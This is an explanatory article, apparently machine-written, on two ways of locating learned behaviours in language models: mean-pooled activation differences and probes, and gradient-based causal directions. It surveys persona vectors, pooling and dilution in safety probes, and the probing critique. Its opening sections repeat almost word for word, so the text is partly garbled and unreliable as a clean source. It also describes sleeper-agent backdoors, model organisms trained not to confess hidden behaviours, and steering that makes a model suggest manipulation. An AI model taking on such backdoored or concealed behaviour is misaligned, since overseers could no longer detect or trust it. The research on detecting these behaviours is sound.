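# Mean-pooled hidden states and causal directions: two ways to find learned behaviours in neural networks

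## What does it mean to find a learned behaviour inside a network?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how their internal computations produce their outputs. A common task is to locate a particular behaviour inside a trained network. For example, a language model may flatter its users, refuse certain requests, or recommend reckless investments. A researcher who notices this in the model's answers may want to monitor the behaviour inside the network or remove it. Both require connecting the behaviour to something in the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

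Researchers connect a behaviour to the numbers inside a network in two main ways. They can average the numbers over many texts and look for what differs when the behaviour is present. Or they can work out, usually with calculus, which changes to the numbers would alter what the network does next. The two methods often pick out different things in the same network. Understanding why requires a rough picture of how a language model computes.

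### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (several thousand of them in a large model). The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. If h(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ−1, layer ℓ performs two additions:

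h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector is usually called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or activation.

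After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the (normalised) hidden state. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. We can therefore translate the last hidden state directly into tokens. We can't do this for a hidden state halfway through the network, because many layers have yet to process it and we can't tell from its values alone what they will do.

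### What counts as a learned behaviour

A model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A learned behaviour is any regularity in the model's output that this training installs or strengthens. Some learned behaviours are little more than a topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on invented facts about baking cakes, a model that came to favour cats after training on sequences of numbers, and models that must hide a secret word while giving hints about it. Others are closer to a persona. Some models in the same study learned to give risky financial advice and became misaligned in matters far from finance. Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour. A backdoor is a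 behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent" that acts normally when its prompt indicates the year 2023 and dangerously when it indicates 2024.

To test methods for finding learned behaviours, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others, like a secret loyalty to a country, may appear only when a relevant subject comes up. Half of the models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Combining the 14 behaviours and these two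 methods with two kinds of further training, both meant to stop the models from confessing, produced 56 models. Because a behaviour is primarily a fact about a model's outputs, the team could check that each one was present by grading the model's responses in 50 scenarios, without examining its hidden states or locating the behaviour inside the network.

The phrase "when the behaviour is present" can also refer to two comparisons. A researcher can feed one model two sets of texts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not. Or the researcher can feed the same texts to a fine-tuned model and its base model, and subtract one hidden state from the other, which is called model diffing. If the behaviour is a backdoor, the first comparison requires someone to know the trigger already. The second can be made without knowing the trigger, but if none of the texts contains it, the difference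 may show nothing about what the trigger would do.

### Concepts as directions

Both approaches usually rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. A direction is a vector of length 1, written here as v. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the concept is present in a hidden state h, and adding a positive multiple of v to h makes it more present. A classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman".

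## What does it mean to find a learned behaviour inside a network?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how their internal computations produce their outputs. A common task is to find where a trained network holds a particular behaviour. For example, a language model may flatter its users, refuse certain requests or recommend reckless investments. A researcher who notices this in the model's answers may want to monitor the behaviour inside the network or remove it. To do either, the researcher has to connect the behaviour to something in the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

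Researchers connect the numbers inside a network to a behaviour in two main ways. One is to average the numbers over many texts and look for what differs when the behaviour is present. The other is to work out, usually with calculus, which changes to the numbers would alter what the network does next. The two methods often pick out different things in the same network.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (several thousand of them in a large model). The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. If h(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ−1, layer ℓ performs two additions:

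h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention module, Attn, moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector is usually called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added. Its value at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation.

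After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the (normalised) hidden state. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token, so the last hidden state can be read directly as a set of likely next tokens. A hidden state halfway through the network can't be read directly in this way, because many layers still have to process it and its values alone don't show what those layers will do.

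### What counts as a learned behaviour

A model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A learned behaviour is any regularity in the model's output that such training installs or strengthens. It can be little more than a topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on invented facts about baking cakes, a model that came to favour cats after training on sequences of numbers, and models that must hide a secret word while giving hints about it. A learned behaviour can also be closer to a persona, as in other models from the same study that learned to give risky financial advice and became misaligned more generally. Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour. A backdoor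 is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent" that acts normally when the context indicates 2023 and dangerously when it indicates 2024.

To test methods for finding learned behaviours, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, like flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others, like a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only when a relevant subject comes up. Half of the models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Each model then went through one of two kinds of training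 not to confess its behaviour, which brought the total to 56 models. The team checked that the models had the behaviours by running each one through 50 scenarios and grading its responses, without examining hidden states. Such a check can establish that a model has a behaviour, because behaviours are defined by outputs, but finding where the behaviour is located inside the network is a separate task.

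The phrase "when the behaviour is present" also covers two comparisons. A researcher can feed one model two sets of texts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not. Or the researcher can feed the same texts to a fine-tuned model and its base model and subtract one hidden state from the other, which is called model diffing. For a backdoor, the first comparison requires someone to know the trigger already. Model diffing can be done without knowing the trigger, but if none of the texts contains it, the difference may show nothing about what the trigger would do.

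### Concepts as directions

Both approaches usually rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, given by a vector v of length 1. If this holds for a concept, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the concept is present in a hidden state h, and adding a positive multiple of v to h strengthens the concept. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the vector from "man" to "woman".

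How far the assumption holds is still an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, have refuted the strong version. The weak version survives mostly because it is so hard to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The choice of concept made a large difference in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its hidden states were 62–75% accurate when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, and 99% accurate when the categories were "mine" and "yours".

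The simplest way to obtain a direction is to take the average hidden state for texts with the behaviour, subtract the average for texts without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the mean-difference direction. The method requires one vector per text, which researchers often get by averaging hidden states over token positions (mean pooling).

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled hidden states. It computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, and converts the result into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b so that the predictions fit the labels. The vector w then serves as a direction, which can differ from the mean-difference direction because w is trained to separate the two classes, and a small but consistent difference can separate them better than a large, noisy one.

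Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to induce refusal, with v as the mean-difference direction between prompts that call for refusal and harmless ones.

Ablation removes a direction v from the hidden state h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v is a unit vector. This sets the component along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the behaviour disappears, something later in the network depended on that component. If the behaviour persists, we can conclude less, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path.

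The Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a later quantity y, such as the vector of logits, changes with the hidden state h. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in y changes as the j-th number in h changes, so a small change δ in h changes y by approximately Jδ. When y is a single number, J has only one row, the gradient, which points in the direction that raises y fastest per unit of distance. The gradient is therefore a causal direction, meaning one chosen for its effect on later computation. Each Jacobian describes small changes around one particular hidden state, but averaging Jacobians over many texts gives a more general matrix. The Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses such an average to read hidden states as words.

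### Two views of where a behaviour is

A model may refuse some requests and comply with others. On the representation view, refusal is located wherever the hidden states differ between the two cases. On the causal view, it is located wherever changing the hidden states would change whether the model refuses. Researchers use averages and probes to find the differences, and Jacobians and interventions to find where a change would affect refusal.

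Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between how a network forms a representation and how it uses it. A claim about formation covers the path from the input to the hidden state, and it holds if some linear function of the hidden state recovers the concept to within a stated error. A claim about use covers the path from the hidden state to the output, and it holds if editing the representation produces the corresponding change in the model's behaviour. A successful probe supports only the claim about formation, since a network can compute something that no later layer uses.

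*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example to show what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim. If the hidden states at some layer predict refusal, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both these hidden states and the refusal. If overwriting the hidden states changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This still does not establish that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

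The causal view has limits too. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines its standard measure, the indirect effect, as the difference in some outcome between a normal run and a run in which the experimenter sets one component to a different value. The choice of that value (zero, an average, or the value from another input) significantly affects which components turn out to matter, so two careful experimenters can get different answers from the same network. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses "causal" only for the effect of modifying the hidden state at a given layer. If pushing the hidden state along some direction changes the output, that does not show that the network ordinarily uses that direction.

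### Detecting, naming and changing

"Finding" a behaviour is also ambiguous. It can mean detecting from hidden states whether the behaviour is present in a given text or model, naming it in words, or changing it. Naming it matters most when nobody knows what training has installed. Mueller and colleagues argue that a study's goal determines what counts as success, and that whether humans understand the parts being edited matters less when the goal is only to edit a behaviour.

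The best method for one of these jobs can be poor at another. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored detection and steering separately, using sets of 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Mean-difference directions and linear probes were about equally good at detection, with average scores of 0.942 and 0.940 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At steering, mean-difference directions scored 0.239 out of 2 and linear probes 0.098, both far below the 0.894 for putting the request in the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how a model handles conflicting instructions. There, the direction that separated the classes best raised the target behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156 when added to the hidden states, while an average of several probe directions raised it to 0.530.

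*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, compared the Jacobian lens with the simpler logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate hidden state. Although the Jacobian lens is built on causal effects, its advantage over the logit lens was in reading a concept rather than changing it. It read a truth as present inside the model in 25 of 29 cases, and the logit lens was not an adequate substitute. But the logit lens was sufficient for removing the direction that suppressed the truth. The study covered only 29 cases in one model, however, and the Jacobian lens was better than a linear probe at both reading and removal.

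### A network with two numbers

A small example shows how the two views can differ. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, (h1, h2), and the output is 5 × h2. When a certain behaviour is present, the average hidden state shifts by (10, 0.5).

The squared length of this shift is 10² + 0.5² = 100.25, and h1 accounts for 99.75% of it. The mean-difference direction is the shift scaled to length 1, about (0.999, 0.050), so it lies almost entirely along h1. But the output does not depend on h1. Its gradient is (0, 5), which points along h2. The change in h2 accounts for only 0.25% of the squared length but produces the whole change in the output, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The cosine between the mean-difference direction and the gradient is about 0.05, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

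For steering, the gradient direction is twenty times as effective per unit of length. A step of length 1 along it changes the output by 5, while the same step along the mean-difference direction changes the output by 0.25. Adding the entire mean shift, which has a length of about 10, produces the full change of 2.5, but a step of 0.5 along the gradient direction does the same. Longer steps have a drawback in real models. Wu and colleagues found that, for every steering method they tried, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

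The ranking reverses for detection. Suppose h1 and h2 also vary from text to text, each with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour then shifts h1 by ten standard deviations and h2 by half of one, so a classifier that uses h1 will almost never be wrong, while one that uses only h2 will misclassify about 40% of texts. Ablating h2 removes the behaviour's effect on the output, but a probe on h1 will still detect the behaviour as reliably as before.

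## How is a behaviour located by averaging hidden states?

In the two-number example, the average shift was given. A researcher studying a real model has to compute it from texts that each produce many hidden states at every layer. The choice of texts, layer and token positions affects what the resulting direction represents.

### From texts to a direction

After collecting texts with and without the behaviour, the researcher chooses a layer from which to take the hidden states. Many studies use a layer near the middle, because early layers have combined little information across tokens and the last layers mostly prepare the next token. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and grading of short answers, used one layer at about half of each model's depth. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the layers of a 7-billion-parameter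 Llama chat model and found that steering improved up to about layer 13 and then got worse. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection.

The researcher then chooses which token positions to use, usually the whole text, the model's response, or the last token alone. Because each position receives information from all earlier ones, the last hidden state can reflect the entire text, but only in compressed form. Some positions can reveal the label. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same unfinished true statement after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. They used only the statement's 7 tokens, out of 56, because a classifier given the instruction's tokens could have identified the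 label directly from its words.

Mean pooling turns the hidden states at the chosen positions into one vector. If text x has T chosen positions and h(t) is the hidden state at position t, the pooled vector is

h̄(x) = (1/T) × [h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)]

Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the averages of h̄(x) over the texts with and without the behaviour. In symbols, the mean-difference direction is

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

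where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Every text counts equally, however long it is. Since the dot product is linear, v·h̄(x) equals the average of v·h(t) over the chosen tokens. The researcher can therefore score each token separately and see which ones contribute most to a text's total.

Many pipelines also centre the data by subtracting the average of all the pooled vectors from each one. This doesn't change μ⁺ − μ⁻, because it subtracts the same vector from both means. But it does affect methods that compare texts by the angle between their vectors, since hidden states often share a large component that makes them all look similar.

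If the texts are labelled, the researcher can train a linear probe on the pooled vectors instead of subtracting class means. If the texts are unlabelled, a common approach is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, then a clustering algorithm to group nearby vectors.

### Why averaging removes unrelated content

A pooled vector reflects everything in a text, including its topic and vocabulary. Suppose the vector is a part c, which depends on this other content, plus a fixed shift b if the behaviour is present. Subtracting the mean vector of texts without the behaviour from the mean vector of texts with it then gives b plus the difference between the two averages of c. If the other content is unrelated to the behaviour, this difference in averages shrinks as the number of texts grows. With N independent texts per class, its standard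 deviation along any direction is √(2/N) times that of c, or a tenth for 200 texts per class.

Matched pairs can remove c with far fewer texts, because if both members of a pair have the same c, subtracting one from the other cancels it. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs nearly meet this condition, since the statement is identical in both members. But if content and behaviour vary together, averaging can't separate them. For example, if all the reckless advice concerns money and all the sensible advice concerns cooking, μ⁺ − μ⁻ includes the difference between money and cooking, and adding more texts of the same sort only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

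Im and Li proved that the mean difference is optimal in one specific sense. Let D be the difference between the two hidden states in a pair. Among all fixed vectors u that could be added to the states without the behaviour, the average of D minimises the expected squared distance to the states with it. The reason is that

E‖D − u‖² = E‖D − E[D]‖² + ‖E[D] − u‖²

where E denotes an average over pairs. The first term on the right doesn't depend on u, and the second is zero only when u = E[D]. The theorem concerns moving one set of hidden states onto another, however, and the model's output appears nowhere in it. Whether the move changes behaviour is a question for experiments.

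In experiments that steered the model on multiple-choice questions about refusal, the average probability of the answer that showed refusal was 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with a classifier's direction, and 64.5% with the first principal component of the differences. The principal component did poorly because the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction along which the behaviour varies. However, on questions where the model already preferred the refusal answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 33.5 percentage points. The vector points from states without the behaviour to states with it, so adding it to states that already have the behaviour is not guaranteed to strengthen it.

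### Persona vectors

The best-known application of mean differences to learned behaviours is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for character traits such as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), "evil" and a tendency to invent facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes the procedure. The researcher provides only the name of a trait and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researcher averages its hidden states over the tokens of each response and subtracts the mean for the discouraging prompts from the mean for the encouraging ones. This produces one vector per layer, and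 the researcher keeps the one that steers the model most strongly.

A model told to show a trait doesn't always show it, so some studies filter the responses. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studied altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, had another language model rate each response from 0 to 100. The study kept a pair of responses only if the one meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

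Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict and control traits. To predict a trait, they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and computed its dot product with the persona vector. The result predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. A vector built by averaging over responses can therefore be useful at a single prompt token. To control a trait, they added multiples of the vector while the model wrote. With the vector for "evil", a multiple of 0.5 made the advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 made the model suggest manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produced extreme content. Negative multiples suppressed the trait.

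The researchers also used persona vectors in fine-tuning. Adding a persona vector to the hidden states during training reduced how far the model itself had to shift in that direction to fit the data, which prevented some unwanted changes in personality. The vectors could also be used to screen training examples beforehand, by measuring how far each one departed from the base model's own states along the direction of the trait. This screening found problematic examples that text-based filters had missed.

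Later work has scaled the method up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits, using 40 prompts to elicit each. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) made vectors for 240 traits and, separately, for over 275 characters, such as a teacher and a trickster. It then used PCA to find how the vectors differ. Lambert reports that the main difference among the characters was how closely each resembled the model's default assistant persona.

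One weakness of using contrasting system prompts is that a vector for "evil" may partly represent having received an instruction to be evil. Averaging over only the response tokens does not prevent this, because attention has already carried information from the prompt into the response. Tests on ordinary prompts and on fine-tuned models, where there is no such instruction, are better evidence that the vector represents the trait.

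### Clustering when nobody knows the behaviour

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait. If nobody knows what to look for, a researcher can cluster pooled states and check what each cluster's members have in common. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved around a small grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. They split the reasoning that the model wrote before each move into 153,622 sentences and averaged the layer-15 hidden states over each sentence to get a vector of 2,880 numbers. They then sampled 25,000 of these vectors, used PCA to reduce each to 100 numbers (keeping 77.8% of the variance), and scaled them all to the same length.

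They then ran k-means with 12 clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of 12 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. It always produces 12 clusters, whether or not the data fall into natural groups. The team also tried HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and treats everything outside them as noise. It labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, which suggests most of the pooled states did not belong to well-separated groups. The team chose k-means for the main analysis partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster.

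To check whether the clusters were meaningful, the team compared them with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or working out a move. They measured agreement using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a sentence's cluster provides no information about its label and 1 if clusters and labels match exactly. The score was 0.131 across 20,366 sentences. Labelling errors may partly explain the low score. A language model wrote the labels, and its precision against human judgement ranged from 0.91 for sentences that state a conclusion to 0.32 for those that check earlier work. Because the agreement was so weak, the team referred to the clusters by number instead of naming them.

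The clusters did correlate with the model's decisions to some extent. The team interrupted the reasoning and forced an answer to track which move the model preferred and find the point after which that preference stopped changing. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at this point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. Four clusters were more common than expected where the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse. Averaged states can therefore contain information about a decision even if they don't divide into categories a person would recognise, though this correlation can't establish that they influence the decision.

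Clustering may give clearer results if the researcher subtracts shared content first. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for the training examples that had caused changes in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. They compared the model before and after a stage of training on 378,341 preference pairs, each a prompt with one accepted and one rejected response. For each test prompt, they ran both versions' responses through the earlier version, averaged the hidden states over each response's tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. They did the same with the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair. Because the two responses being compared always answer the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of the prompt's topic.

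They then calculated the cosine similarity between every test difference and every training difference in a random sample. They grouped rows and columns of the resulting matrix that had similar patterns, using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. In one group of test prompts, the model had learned to put headings in bold, and in another it had learned to write longer replies to greetings. In a third, it had started to comply with harmful requests that included detailed instructions. In the matching training pairs, a harmful answer had been mistakenly marked as the accepted one. Similar groups appeared in other random samples. A person still had to look at each group and decide which behaviour it represented.

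Xiao and Aranguri followed up one of these behaviours, in which a harmless instruction such as a word limit made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They averaged the differences from 150 examples into a single direction, ranked all the training pairs by similarity to it, and retrained the model without the top 30,000. The rate of harmful responses fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% when they removed 30,000 random pairs. Keeping the top-ranked pairs but swapping their accepted and rejected responses reduced the rate to 1.7%, though swapping random pairs also reduced it to 5.0%. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, choosing them by a language model's toxicity ratings of each response worked better than using the averaged direction. Still, the retraining shows that mean-pooled differences can help researchers find the training data that causes a behaviour.

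### When only a few tokens matter

Averaging over tokens works less well if the behaviour affects only a few of them. Suppose a behaviour shifts 4 of a text's 200 tokens by 5 units along some direction, and unrelated noise has a standard deviation of 2 at each token. The average over the whole text shifts by 4 × 5 / 200 = 0.1. If the noise is independent from token to token, its standard deviation in the average is 2/√200, or about 0.14. The shift is then only 0.7 times the noise, and a classifier with its threshold halfway between the two classes would misclassify about 36% of texts. If the researcher averages only the four affected tokens, the shift is 5, the noise is 2/√4 = 1, and the error rate falls to about 0.6%.

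Noise is correlated across the tokens of a real text, because they share a topic and a style and because attention copies information between them. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ and each token has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of T tokens has variance σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. With ρ = 0.1, the noise in the 200-token average rises from 0.14 to 0.65, and the ratio falls to 0.15. The ratio for the four-token average falls only slightly, to 4.4. Attention can also help by spreading information about the behaviour to later tokens, so that a few telling words shift many hidden states.

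Dilution can be severe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested some of the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or within very large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.7% of the harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts.

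The simplest way to reduce dilution is to leave out positions that can't be informative. Bajwa and Poesio dropped the formatting markers that chat software adds to each message. These markers had made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training texts and were identical in both classes. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, kept only the last token of each text when they built a mean-difference direction to detect violations of written rules. On the kind of data it was built from, the direction had an AUROC (the probability that a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other) of 0.952.

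If the important positions vary from text to text, the probe can learn to find them. Attention pooling replaces the equal weights 1/T with weights proportional to exp(q·h(t)), where training chooses the vector q, so that tokens whose states align with q count for more. Max pooling keeps only the highest-scoring token. The results from Kramár and colleagues show the trade-off between them:

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
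|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Attention pooling still gives some weight to every token, and in a long enough text the small weights add up. Max pooling avoids this, but the longer the text, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score highly. Taking the highest average over short windows was a better compromise, since a false alarm then requires high scores across a window. Kramár and colleagues also got attention pooling to work by training it on long prompts, but this took 22 times as much compute.

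Mean pooling does well when the evidence is spread throughout a text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six methods of detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Whether it could often depends on the whole context. Attention and mean pooling were among the best methods, and using only the last token did consistently badly. With small training sets, mean pooling was the best, probably because it has no weights to learn. Averages can miss patterns in how hidden states vary across a text, so *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also considers covariance pooling, which records how pairs of coordinates vary together across tokens.

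Averaging over more texts also counters dilution, but it only improves the estimate of the direction. In the example with independent noise, 100 texts per class reduce the noise in the difference of class means to 0.02, a fifth of the shift. A new text still has to be classified on its own, with the original ratio of 0.7. The estimated direction may also be poor, because noise accumulates over all the vector's coordinates. If the noise is equally large in each of 4,000 dimensions, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the true one. Using the right four tokens raises this to about 0.49. Real noise is usually concentrated in fewer dimensions, which makes the problem less severe.

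### Outlier dimensions and confounds

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the others, often at the first token of a text. If such a coordinate averages 1,000 and varies by 1%, its standard deviation is 10, twice the shift in the dilution example. The constant part cancels when the researcher subtracts class means, but the variation may not. PCA and k-means are especially sensitive to this variation because both give more weight to coordinates that vary more. Standardising each coordinate to the same variance prevents this extra weighting, but it also amplifies coordinates that contain only noise.

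Outliers can also make a difference in text length look like a sign of the behaviour. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, mean pooling gives about 50 for a text of 20 tokens and about 5 for a text of 200. A behaviour that makes texts shorter would seem to have a strong direction along that coordinate. Leaving out the first token fixes this problem, but differences in topic and style remain.

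Researchers try to remove such confounds when they build their data. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. McKenzie and colleagues found that their first synthetic examples relied too much on particular words, so they trained a classifier on word counts and removed texts it could classify too easily from words like "minor" or "trivial". For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio included cases where the user was right and the model honestly agreed. These made up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, and a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them.

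High accuracy is weak evidence without such controls. Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier based on word counts, with no access to the rules, could solve four of seven public benchmarks for rule compliance. When they tested their direction on kinds of data it was not derived from, its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as the word-count classifier's. When they deleted the rule from each text or replaced it with another, the direction detected violations as accurately as before. It must therefore have been responding to the situation described rather than to whether that situation broke the rule.

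## Why might a direction that can be read have no effect on the output?

A direction can track a behaviour perfectly without helping to produce it, which is the main objection to locating behaviours with averages and probes. Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, and that training does not require the model's later layers to depend on the direction the probe finds.

Many directions in a hidden state have almost no effect on a given output. If the output is a single number, such as one token's logit, a small change to the hidden state affects it only through the change's component along the gradient, to a first approximation. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, this leaves 3,999 independent directions, all perpendicular to the gradient, that have no effect. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, with the gradient. Directions found by averaging are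 not random, so we need experiments to find out how often they affect the output.

### The critique of probing

Researchers who studied how networks process language raised this objection before chat models became common. They trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from hidden states. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of this work, Belinkov (2021) points out that early researchers mostly assumed a model used whatever a probe could find.

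Two of the experiments in the review cast doubt on this assumption. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that probes could still score well by memorising them, so high accuracy can reflect the probe rather than the model. Linear probes were less prone to this than more complex ones. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' hidden states.

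In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the information a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's final step and measured how its predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's normal accuracy was about 94% in the main experiment because it could see the word it had to predict.

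| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries, but removing parts of speech did serious damage while removing phrase boundaries did none. Across the study's six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085, though six is too few to measure a correlation precisely.

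The method removes only the information about a property that a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove other features that correlate with the property. When applied to the grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so we can learn little from that result about grammatical relations in particular.

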